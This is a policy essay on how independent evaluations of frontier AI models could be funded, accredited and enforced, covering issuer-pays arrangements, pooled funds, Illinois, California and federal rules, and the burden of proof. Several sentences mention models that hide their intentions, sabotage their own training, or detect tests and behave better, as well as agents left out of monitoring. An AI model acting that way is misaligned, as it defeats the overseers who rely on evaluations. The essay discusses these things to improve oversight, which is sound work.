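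METR still accepts free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A theft gives some idea of their value. METR (2026) reported that attackers who stole one of its keys in March used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks, all of them free credits from a developer. METR was slow to notice, partly because it wasn't paying the bill and the key had no spending limit. The $600,000 reflects the thieves' use rather than METR's, but a non-profit that had to buy access on that scale would need much more money from donors.

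Developers also give METR access to unreleased models, and money cannot replace that access. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 12 of them as partnerships with developers. The three it produced without any company's involvement all covered Chinese models from DeepSeek or Qwen, which anyone could download.

This dependence has affected what METR publishes. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, as a careful evaluator might do with any weak claim. But it also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety, which customers and regulators would presumably find useful. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that METR again took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face break-in but let OpenAI redact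 its report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### Five ways to pay

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Who can end the work | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer-pays | The developer under test | The developer | The developer | Evaluators soften reports to win the next contract |
| Philanthropy | Foundations and individual donors | Donors choose whom to fund; evaluators mostly choose what to test | Donors, by not renewing a grant; developers, by withdrawing access | Good tests of the risks donors care about and few tests of anything else |
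| Government budget | Taxpayers | A public agency, which may do the work itself | Ministers or legislators | A new government cuts the budget or changes the questions |
| Pooled fund | All the companies, through a fee | The fund's administrator | The administrator | A slow fund, or one that favours evaluators the companies like |
| Insurers or customers | Whoever insures or buys the system | The insurer or customer | The insurer or customer | Nobody pays to look for harm to outsiders |

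Under the issuer-pays model, the AI company chooses and pays its tester. This is quick to set up, charges the company that creates the risk, and lets it hire the specialist it needs. But the company can also pass over strict testers, as bond issuers can with credit rating agencies.

Illinois will nevertheless require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028, according to MINT. Charnock and colleagues quote the law as requiring each developer to "annually retain a third party". The auditor must be financially independent of frontier companies, but an auditor who depends on one of them for next year's contract is independent only in a narrow sense. Anthropic's direct funding of Accenture has the same weakness. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation.

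Philanthropy can fund testing without the developer's money, but Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call it unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors have also paid for work that a regulator needed. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable money, described a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month project testing AI models for manipulation. The project was to give the EU AI Office measurements it needed before it could use new enforcement powers. Another grant paid for related tests by the research organisation FAR.AI. If a regulator relies on gifts like these, donors can influence which parts of a law it can enforce.

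A government can pay for tests from its own budget without running them. Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish tests that governments develop themselves from those they develop with contractors. Either way, the evaluator does not need an AI company's money, and a permanent agency can build expertise between contracts. But Kalkar and colleagues warn that political shifts, funding restrictions and public-sector salary caps can weaken government-run bodies. Salary caps may matter most, since government testers could earn far more at the companies they test.

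#### Insurers and customers

Insurers have paid for safety testing before. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first TÜV, as Germany's independent inspection bodies are called. An insurer wants inspectors to find defects because it has to pay for the damage if a boiler explodes.

Koivula and Tlaie hope insurers will similarly charge AI companies less if they pass credible assessments. They admit this is harder for AI, because a disaster could affect the whole world at once. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion of capital can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend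 more than that on prevention. The developer might not buy insurance unless the law makes it liable for the damage.

Customers have good reason to check whether a system works for them, but often cannot get the information they need. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its own algorithmic system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely data, which impeded later audits. A small business would probably find it even harder to get information from a frontier developer. A customer who pays for a test also has little reason to ask whether the model could help someone attack a stranger.

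### How a pooled fund would work

Under a pooled fund, companies still pay for testing but no longer hire their own testers. Kalkar and colleagues have published the most detailed design for such a fund. They have a stake in the idea because their organisations could presumably bid for some of the work.

Their plan starts with a law that makes companies pay in advance and allows legal action against those that don't. Each company's fee would reflect the likely amount of work, given how often its models change and how hard they are to assess. An oversight body would decide which evaluators qualify. A separate fund administrator would collect the fees, assign the evaluators and pay them. It would operate under the oversight body but have its own governance that excludes companies and evaluators. A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget, and an independent auditor would check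 its accounts every year.

Evaluators would bid for each assessment by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee would reject evaluators without the necessary skill or security before comparing prices. If several evaluators qualified, it would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications, but could not choose the replacement.

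The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data and when it delivered the final report. Payment would depend on whether the evaluator followed the approved plan and used certified staff, not on the results. Evaluators would get no extra money for finding more faults, presumably because paying per fault would reward them for padding reports with trivial ones. The oversight body would see the findings, but the administrator would not. The oversight body would also review the quality of each evaluator's work, and these reviews would influence later assignments.

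The fund would also keep a protected reserve to repeat assessments, investigate incidents and test whether fixes worked. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this spending. This may be the most useful part of the plan, because a company that has paid for a reassuring report has no reason to pay for another assessment. The rest of the money would pay for ordinary assessments, public reporting, administration, and grants for training, shared methods and new evaluators.

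#### What the design borrows

The precedent for the compulsory fee is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies and is itself overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Public companies and securities brokers have to fund the board and can face legal action if they refuse. But the fee pays for the board, and companies still hire their own auditors, so the PCAOB offers a precedent for collecting the money but not for assigning evaluators.

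American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their trials, and the agency decides whether to approve the drugs. A company that gets an unfavorable review cannot take its drug to another American regulator, which removes the usual risk that a paid reviewer will be lenient to keep a client. However, companies run the trials themselves.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its Research and Review Committees work independently of these sponsors and of each other. Kalkar and colleagues use this example to suggest that public money can supplement the companies' fees if funders take no part in reviewing the work.

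Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta funded it through an irrevocable trust, starting with $130 million over six years. The trust's legal entity holds the board members' contracts, and the trustees must approve any termination, so Meta cannot dismiss a member on its own. But the board depends on Meta to add money to the trust, which gives the company influence over whether the board survives.

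None of these four bodies assigns private evaluators to companies. The best evidence for that part of the plan is the Gujarat experiment, where auditors became more accurate under a system that included random assignment and central payment.

Koivula and Tlaie had proposed a simpler fund a year earlier. Companies might pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimated that each top company would pay about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and rotate them. The Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by bringing in the first members and money, without waiting for a law.

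The sums are small by the industry's standards. Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, several times what a top company would pay into this fund. Companies would also have to give up choosing who tests them, which is probably a bigger obstacle to a pool than the cost.

### What a harsh report costs

Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year, including $3 million from one developer, and could not find other clients in time to replace that money. The developer has a 10 per cent chance of taking its work elsewhere after a mild report and a 60 per cent chance after a harsh one. The harsh report would therefore cost the evaluator an expected $1.5 million more than the mild one.

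Now suppose the evaluator earns the same amount from a pooled fund that assigns its work. The developer can object to the evaluator only on limited grounds, so a harsh report raises the chance of losing the assignment from 10 to only 15 per cent. If the evaluator does lose it, the fund provides other work worth 80 per cent as much.

| | Direct payment | Pool with assigned work |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the work after a mild report | 10% | 10% |
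| Chance of losing the work after a harsh report | 60% | 15% |
| Share of the lost income that other work replaces | 0% | 80% |
| Expected cost of being harsh | $1.5 million | $30,000 |

In the direct-payment case, the average understates the pressure. If the evaluator spends $9.5 million a year, mostly on salaries, losing the contract would leave it $2.5 million short and force it to cut about a quarter of its spending. Its managers would probably consider that loss before publishing.

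The reserve also makes a soft report risky. Suppose the fund repeats one assessment in five, repeats expose half of the soft reports they check, and an evaluator caught this way loses $3 million of work. A soft report then has an expected cost of $300,000, ten times that of a harsh one. With the same spot checks under direct payment, an evaluator would still come out $1.2 million ahead by being soft. With these numbers, spot checks alone would not remove the incentive to be soft while the developer controls the contract.

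These numbers are invented, and different ones would narrow the gap. An evaluator with a waiting list of clients might replace two thirds of the lost income, which would cut the cost of a harsh report under direct payment to $500,000. An evaluator might also value its reputation at more than $500,000.

The non-profit evaluator Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue, close to the 30 per cent in the example, came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. But these were unrestricted donations, and Transluce received nothing directly from the companies. As of November 2026, it had carried out no paid evaluations, though its policy allows them if it discloses the payment.

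Anthropic cannot cancel its employees' gifts as it could cancel a contract, and employees who donate to an evaluator may want it to be tough on their employer. But they may also like their colleagues and not want their shares in the company to fall. Transluce bars funders from editorial control and keeps staff with a significant financial interest in a developer away from evaluations of its models. Even with these rules, Transluce would still care about losing a third of its revenue. Its openness at least helps readers judge this risk for themselves, which is harder to do for the clients and donors of most evaluators.

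### Objections to a pool

A fund that invited bids for every assessment could be too slow. Leading developers release a new model every two months, so if choosing an evaluator took six weeks, only about two weeks would remain before the next release. Incidents need an even faster response. METR agreed on 29 July to investigate seven questions about the Hugging Face break-in and published its answers on 26 August, but a committee could easily have spent that month reviewing proposals.

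The fund could avoid much of this delay by assigning evaluators to a company for a year or two instead of to a single model. It would still need to rotate them, and it could use its reserve to keep a team on call for incidents.

Capture is a more serious objection, because a pool frees evaluators from individual developers but may make them all depend on one payer. In the example, the evaluator would receive its entire $10 million from the fund. Suppose developers lobbied the administrator so successfully that a harsh report raised the evaluator's chance of losing all that work by 15 percentage points. The report's expected cost to the evaluator would then be $1.5 million, the same as under direct payment. Losing the fund's work might also force the evaluator to close, whereas an evaluator dropped by one developer can look for another client.

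Compulsory fees reduce this danger because a company cannot threaten to leave. A company can leave a voluntary fund, and if it supplied a quarter of the budget, the administrator would find it hard to ignore its complaints. Keeping findings from the administrator should help a little, although the administrator could still learn about a harsh report from the press.

The administrator might also send evaluators with the wrong expertise. An expert on biological weapons may be little use for judging whether a model would sabotage its own training. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes only a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, so rotation may mean that two organisations take turns. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give technical advice on what an assessment requires, which should prevent the worst mistakes. The companies'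 right to object needs tighter limits, because if only three evaluators are qualified, a company could choose its own by having the other two removed.

### Whose priorities would the money serve?

Continuing to rely on philanthropy would avoid a single compulsory payer, but donors have their own interests. Bak-Coleman objects that investors in AI companies also fund evaluators through charities. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in an assessment. He suspects that many people would.

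It is less clear which way such donors would push the results. An investor gains if the public thinks AI is safe, yet some of these donors fund reports that alarm the public. Donors probably have more influence over which subjects get studied, even if they never interfere with a report. A donor who worries mainly about AI escaping human control will tend to fund tests for that, and an evaluator who wants to study mistakes in welfare decisions may have to look elsewhere for money.

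A pool would have a similar problem, because somebody would have to decide which systems need testing and for what. Kalkar and colleagues want to include everyday uses such as hiring and teaching, but among the American laws and bills they reviewed that name a particular risk, most focus on catastrophes. Under their plan, lawmakers, not evaluators, would decide what to test. The public could see and challenge that decision more easily than a foundation's choice of grants, although lawmakers may also neglect risks that matter.

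The best arrangement is probably for a pooled fund to pay for the assessments that the law requires, and for donors and governments to pay for other work. An evaluator in a dispute with the fund could then seek money elsewhere, and a researcher with an unusual idea would not need approval from a committee that developers had lobbied for years. Donors could also pay for reviews of the fund's own reports.

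Companies can give up some of their control over testing without waiting for a law. Anthropic, which already says that pooled funding would be better, could put several years of evaluation money into an irrevocable trust and let people outside the company choose the evaluators. Other developers could join later. The trust would face the same difficulty as the Oversight Board when its money ran low, but until then evaluators would not have to ask Anthropic for their next contract.

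## Who should approve testers and enforce their findings?

A pooled fund would stop developers from choosing their own testers, but somebody would still have to decide which testers are good enough to hire. Somebody would also need the power to act when a developer refuses a test or does badly on one. Kalkar and colleagues point out that nobody yet accredits or certifies AI evaluators, so any consultancy can call itself one.

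Lawmakers and evaluators are trying to fill these gaps with standards for each evaluation, approval schemes for evaluators, and legal duties for developers. These measures depend on each other, because a standard is only advice until somebody checks that evaluators follow it. Even an approved evaluator can do little if the developer has no duty to give it access.

### Standards for a single evaluation

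AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, one of them is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". That wording suits almost any test, but the company and the tester can easily disagree about what is sufficient. A tester might need only a version without safeguards to find out whether a model can write working malware, but would probably also need to read the model's reasoning to find out whether it hides its intentions. In a later letter on embedded evaluators, the Forum asks for much more.

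The standard also says that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. This rule is easy to check, but it would not cover an evaluator whose spouse sits on the company's board without owning shares, or a charity that depends on donations from the company's employees.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is just as loose about access. Developers that sign it promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to their own three access levels:

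- Queries with minimal information count as best practice and might suit a minor update.
- Partial access to the model's inner workings counts as the state of the art and might suit a model much more capable than the last one.
- Full access counts as the innovative option and might suit a step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results.

This is only their interpretation, and a company could argue that best practice is always enough.

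Readers also need to know how much an evaluator's conclusion relies on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. In January 2026, the paper described this level as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

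Suppose a company claims to monitor all 1,000 AI agents working on its systems. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitoring software, find that it works well, and accept the company's account of where it runs. An AAL-2 auditor might also interview the engineers and compare the company's records of running agents with its records of monitored ones. If 40 running agents are missing from the monitoring records, the AAL-1 auditor could have praised the software without learning that those agents existed. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to make sure the company had not faked the records.

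*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that each conclusion state its assumptions and lapse when they stop being true. For example, if a company replaced its monitoring software in March, it could no longer cite a conclusion from a February audit that relied on the old software.

### How a tester would win and lose approval

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an evaluator that a public authority has approved. Kalkar and colleagues would have an oversight body that does no evaluations itself approve IVOs. This body would examine each applicant's expertise, quality controls and handling of conflicts of interest. It would approve each IVO only for certain kinds of work, so an IVO approved to test AI tutors for schools could not automatically test models for hacking ability.

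The oversight body could be a non-profit rather than a government agency. ABET, a non-profit, accredits American engineering degrees through expert peer review. It publishes its criteria, reassesses degrees regularly and allows appeals. *Frontier AI Auditing* favors a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke auditors' accreditation. Its standards would need government approval.

An IVO's staff would need professional certificates, earned partly through practical tests like those forensic laboratories use. Kalkar and colleagues propose hiding some of these tests in evaluators' ordinary work. For AI, an examiner could plant a fault in a model and record which evaluators found it. If examiners did this often enough, readers would learn how often each evaluator approves a faulty model, which they can now only guess from the evaluator's reputation.

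IVOs also could not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. American law similarly bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. But the IVO rule might not stop Accenture from evaluating Anthropic, because Accenture's conflict comes mainly from selling Claude-based services to other businesses. The oversight body would need a broader rule about shared business interests.

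After approving an IVO, the oversight body would review a random selection of its evaluations, along with those that had the most serious consequences or drew credible complaints. It could accept the work, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. If a conclusion was unsupported, the IVO would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, the IVO would receive no new assignments and could lose its approval.

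### Disputes, responses and retests

Kalkar and colleagues give the example of an education company that builds a school tutor on a frontier developer's model. Suppose an IVO wants to know whether the tutor makes more mistakes with children who are still learning English.

Before testing, the IVO would record a plan that names the version, the pupils, the methods and the evidence it needs. It could change the plan later but would have to give reasons, and its report would separate the planned tests from later exploration. This would make it harder to run many tests and report only the most flattering results.

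The IVO might then ask the developer for its training data. If the developer thought the request excessive, it would have to propose an alternative, such as a summary of how much of the data came from people learning English. If the two still disagreed, an independent arbitrator would make a binding decision. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly lets online platforms propose alternatives when researchers ask for data.

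If the evidence never arrived, the IVO could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. Without this option, a company might pass by withholding evidence that would have made it fail.

If the IVO found that the tutor makes more mistakes with these children, it would describe the fault and specify what evidence would show that the company had fixed it. The company could fix the tutor or dispute the finding, and would have to document its reasons either way. After a fix, the IVO would retest the tutor and check that the change had not broken something else. In a technical dispute, other approved IVOs would review the finding. Any remaining disagreement would stay on the record.

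This procedure would deal with much of the silence that researchers now find when they look for companies' responses to serious findings. Different people would receive different versions of the report:

| Recipient | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| The company under test and the oversight body | The full report, including confidential material |
| A regulator or court, when somebody must enforce a correction | The full report, under the same security rules |
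| People settling a dispute | The parts relevant to that dispute |
| The tutor company and the model's developer, if both supplied evidence | Findings about their own system, without the other's secrets |
| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous patterns from many evaluations |
| The public | What the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits |

The public version could contain little detail. METR already publishes far more than an overall result, but companies might treat the required minimum as the most they need to allow. An IVO would provide findings but not decide what happens next. Kalkar and colleagues regard the findings as evidence for regulators, courts, insurers and buyers, and the law would determine what each could do with them.

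### What the laws require

Few existing laws require anyone to test anything. The table compares the main ones with a federal bill.

| Rule | Status | Who must undergo testing or audit | Who does it | How often | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In effect; developers choose whether to sign | Signatories with models that pose systemic risks | Qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions | By model | Fines for breaking the AI Act |
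| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | An independent auditor hired by the developer | Yearly | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by 2028 | Nobody | IVOs approved by the state | When a company chooses | IVOs can lose approval |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registry due by 2029 | Nobody | Registered auditors, for certain audits | No schedule | Auditors can lose registration and face legal action |
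| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted; pilot scheme | Nobody | Up to five approved IVOs | When a company chooses | Help in lawsuits for companies that pass |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Large and very large frontier developers | Auditors; licensed IVOs for very large developers | Yearly audits; IVO assessments every six months | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

Under the AI Act, the law behind the code, the EU can fine a general-purpose AI developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that does not sign the code must still obey the Act, but it can try to show compliance in another way.

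#### Illinois

Illinois is the only American state that will require outside audits of frontier developers. Advocates wanted the same in California and New York, but both states dropped the requirement from their final laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's audit rules. The auditor must know about the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, explain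 any material deviations from the law and recommend improvements.

Law firms disagree about how much the audit covers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say it checks compliance with the whole law. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on developers' safety frameworks. The narrower reading seems more likely because it is based on the law's own words.

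In either case, the auditor will mostly compare a company's behaviour with the company's own promises. A company that has promised only to consider a pause could decide against one and still pass the audit. Even an honest auditor can do little about a vague promise, although a yearly public report may embarrass companies into writing clearer ones.

The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. It must also send the report to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general, but only in redacted form. The attorney general may therefore find it hard to judge whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a violation. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the oversight body would see everything.

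The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, for instance by skipping the audit. But the maximum fine for a repeat violation, $3 million, is only 0.6 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. A large developer could bear that fine more easily than a delayed release, so publicity will probably do more than penalties to make developers comply.

#### California and Connecticut

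California now has a way to approve evaluators but does not require any company to use them. SB 813 (GovBuddy, 2026), signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. The grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. A company may pay its own IVO at "reasonable market rates" if the payment does not depend on the result. The issuer-pays problem therefore remains, though an IVO that favors its clients in its reports could lose its approval.

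AB 1405 covers people who sell audits, whether or not they are IVOs. From January 2029, anyone who offers or conducts certain AI audits in California must first register. SB 813 defines such an audit as a check of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a group that only tests how well a model can hack would probably not have to register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier versions of the bill would have made them wait 12 months after finishing the audit, which would have done more to stop them from going easy on a future employer.

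Assessment by an approved IVO is voluntary in Connecticut, but a company whose product passes gets "evidentiary support" if it is sued, according to Fathom, a philanthropically funded non-profit that campaigned for the scheme. California is more cautious and treats an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

Help in court gives companies a reason to undergo testing, but also to look for the most lenient IVO. If someone is then hurt, a lenient assessment could make it harder for that person to win compensation. Connecticut is at least treating its scheme as an experiment, which a University of Connecticut institute will evaluate before recommending whether to make it permanent.

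#### The federal bill

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill's status as "introduced".

The bill would do more than any of the state laws. It would require yearly audits of whether large developers follow their safety frameworks. For very large developers, IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce would also judge whether the frameworks reduced catastrophic risks enough. This addresses the main weakness of the Illinois audit, because a company that followed its framework could still fail if the framework was poor.

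Under the daily penalty described in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a company that ignored the law for 30 days could owe $30 million for one violation, ten times the most that Illinois can charge for one. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a developer's activities if there were an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million and criminal charges, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether IVOs were still independent of the AI industry.

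An earlier federal draft, from June, would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would have stopped developers from threatening critical evaluators with ruinous legal costs, but it would also have protected careless evaluators from lawsuits by people their mistakes had harmed. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the same draft would have overridden some state AI laws and that industry had complained about its "aggressive auditing regime".

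#### Promises and proposals

The accord between AI companies and the White House is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise to work with outside evaluators is more likely to face bad publicity than a fine. Kalkar and colleagues fear that the accord will make IVOs less credible by letting companies present self-regulation as independent checking. OpenAI itself chose the outside assessors it has signed up under the accord.

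Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the frontier laboratories. His proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), would also let the government block risky training. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give testers time to examine the stronger model. The power to block training would go beyond the state laws in the table and let the government act on a finding before the developer had finished the model.

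### Government testers or approved private ones?

A government could test the models itself instead of approving private testers. A public agency doesn't depend on developers for contracts, and a law could give it a right of access to their models. Without such a law, it may have no more access than a non-profit. For example, Anthropic reportedly left Britain's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing. In the United States, a June executive order set up government review of new frontier models, but that review is also voluntary.

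*Frontier AI Auditing* argues against relying entirely on governments, because they may lack expertise, capacity and speed. Private evaluators can pay higher salaries and specialise. They can also disagree with each other in public more easily than two officials in the same agency could. If a government agency is the only tester, companies have nowhere else to go for a credible test when the agency is slow or its leaders lose interest in AI safety.

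Private testers need a public authority to secure their access and impose penalties. Respondents to a survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues thought IVOs combined with other mechanisms would catch real harms at least as well as IVOs alone.

Private IVOs should probably do most of the testing, and a government laboratory should repeat a random sample of it. In Gujarat, engineering colleges repeated pollution auditors' readings as part of a system that made the auditors more honest. The government could also keep for itself the few tests that require classified knowledge, such as how to build a nuclear weapon.

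The laboratory that repeats the tests should not also license the private testers (IVOs), because it might favour those that use its own methods. The FRONTIER Act does not clearly avoid this problem, because the Department of Commerce would license IVOs while its testing centre, CAISI, would develop the methods and standards.

### Could large developers write the rules?

Large developers have many opportunities to shape these rules. SB 813 requires the working groups advising California on its standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November proposals "regulatory capture" when Amodei published them.

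Kalkar and colleagues see the focus on catastrophe as a subtler form of influence. Under Anthropic's October draft, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" that could kill 50 or more people or cause at least $1 billion of damage. A model that wrongly rejected thousands of job applicants would not meet that threshold. Developers would presumably prefer rules about rare disasters to rules about everyday mistakes, which are much easier to prove.

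But Anthropic did not invent those thresholds, which are almost the same as the ones in California's and Illinois's laws. The word "imminent" is more worrying, because evaluators can often show that a model has a dangerous ability long before they can show that anyone is about to use it.

Excluding developers would not solve the problem either, because their engineers know which tests are practical and which a company could easily game. SB 813 also requires AI safety experts in the working groups. California could reduce the risk of capture by publishing the companies' suggestions and leaving the final decision to people who do not work for them. It could also invite employers, schools and hospitals that use AI, since they have different complaints.

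### Are the methods good enough to enforce?

Requiring a bad test by law can increase the harm it does, because everyone then has to use it. Tests for deception are still unsettled, and an official pass on a poor one could reassure people more than no test would. Testing methods also change quickly. A developer that releases a new model every two months would release about nine between the signing of the Illinois law and its first audits, and about six between yearly audits.

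Kalkar and colleagues would begin with what evaluators can already check and add duties as methods improve. One model is forensic science, where scientists have reviewed the evidence for each technique, including how often it goes wrong and under what conditions. An IVO would have to disclose when it had no reliable way to answer a question.

Many useful checks do not depend on new science. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether its monitoring software covers every agent, and whether managers saw an unfavourable result before a release. These checks would expose a careless or misleading company, though they would not show that a model is safe. The lack of good testing methods is therefore a reason to write modest laws now rather than wait.

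### What about small companies?

A fixed cost hurts a small company more than a large one. A $2 million audit is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but only 0.02 per cent for one with $10 billion. A small company that spends its last spare money on an audit may also have to delay a product, while a large one can hire more lawyers.

Most of these rules avoid the problem by exempting small companies. The Illinois audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a laboratory like Lelapa AI would not need one. The federal bill's threshold is $50 million, according to PolicyRisk, so it could affect some fairly small firms. A company with little revenue might still build a very dangerous model, so a better rule might also consider what the model can do.

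Voluntary schemes can burden small companies too. If hospitals begin to buy only from companies with a state-approved assessment, a start-up will need one to sell to them, even if the law doesn't require it. A pooled fund with fees that rise with a company's size would help, because the largest developers would pay most of the cost.

The rules may also be hard on small evaluators. California's agency estimated that running an earlier version of the AB 1405 scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could pay that, but a three-person group with a new test could not. AB 1405 also exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its requirements. Kalkar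 and colleagues would instead adjust the paperwork to an IVO's size and let small specialists work as subcontractors.

### Who has to prove what?

Even a well-designed testing scheme can leave the public with the burden of proof. If a developer may release a model unless someone shows it is dangerous, the developer benefits whenever the evidence is weak. Anthropic's October draft works this way, because the government would have to wait for a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. American drug companies, by contrast, have to persuade the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective before they can sell it.

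The choice of rule matters most when testers find nothing. Suppose an evaluator tries 300 times to make a model give dangerous help and never succeeds. If the model gave such help in 1 per cent of tries on average, the evaluator would still have about a 5 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The test is good evidence that the true rate is below 1 in 100, but it provides little evidence about whether the rate is below 1 in 10,000. To show that with the same confidence, the evaluator would need about 30,000 tries without the model giving dangerous help.

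The developer can release the model after the first 300 tries if the public has to prove danger, but it has to pay for another 29,700 if it must prove that the rate of dangerous answers is below 1 in 10,000. With millions of users, the difference between the rates that 300 and 30,000 tries can rule out could mean thousands of dangerous answers.

The usual reply is that nobody can prove a model safe. Even 30,000 tries would not prove it if real attackers used methods the evaluator had not thought of, or if the model detected the test and behaved better. A developer that had to rule out every danger could never release anything, and people would go without useful models. Competitors or hostile officials could also easily use testing to block a product.

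The law could require a developer to meet a stated standard of evidence without requiring it to prove perfect safety. The standard could rise with the possible harm. A developer's own tests might be enough for a writing assistant, but the developer of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon could have to satisfy an independent evaluator before releasing it. If the evaluator found the evidence insufficient, the release would have to wait. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to consider how severe and reversible a harm is when deciding which systems need an IVO, and the same criteria could determine who bears the burden of proof.

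In a Quinnipiac poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86 per cent of Americans surveyed supported mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers even if development slowed down. The poll did not establish how strict those standards should be, and people may become less patient when a delay affects a product they want. None of the American state laws in the table would yet require a developer to get an independent evaluator's approval before releasing a model.
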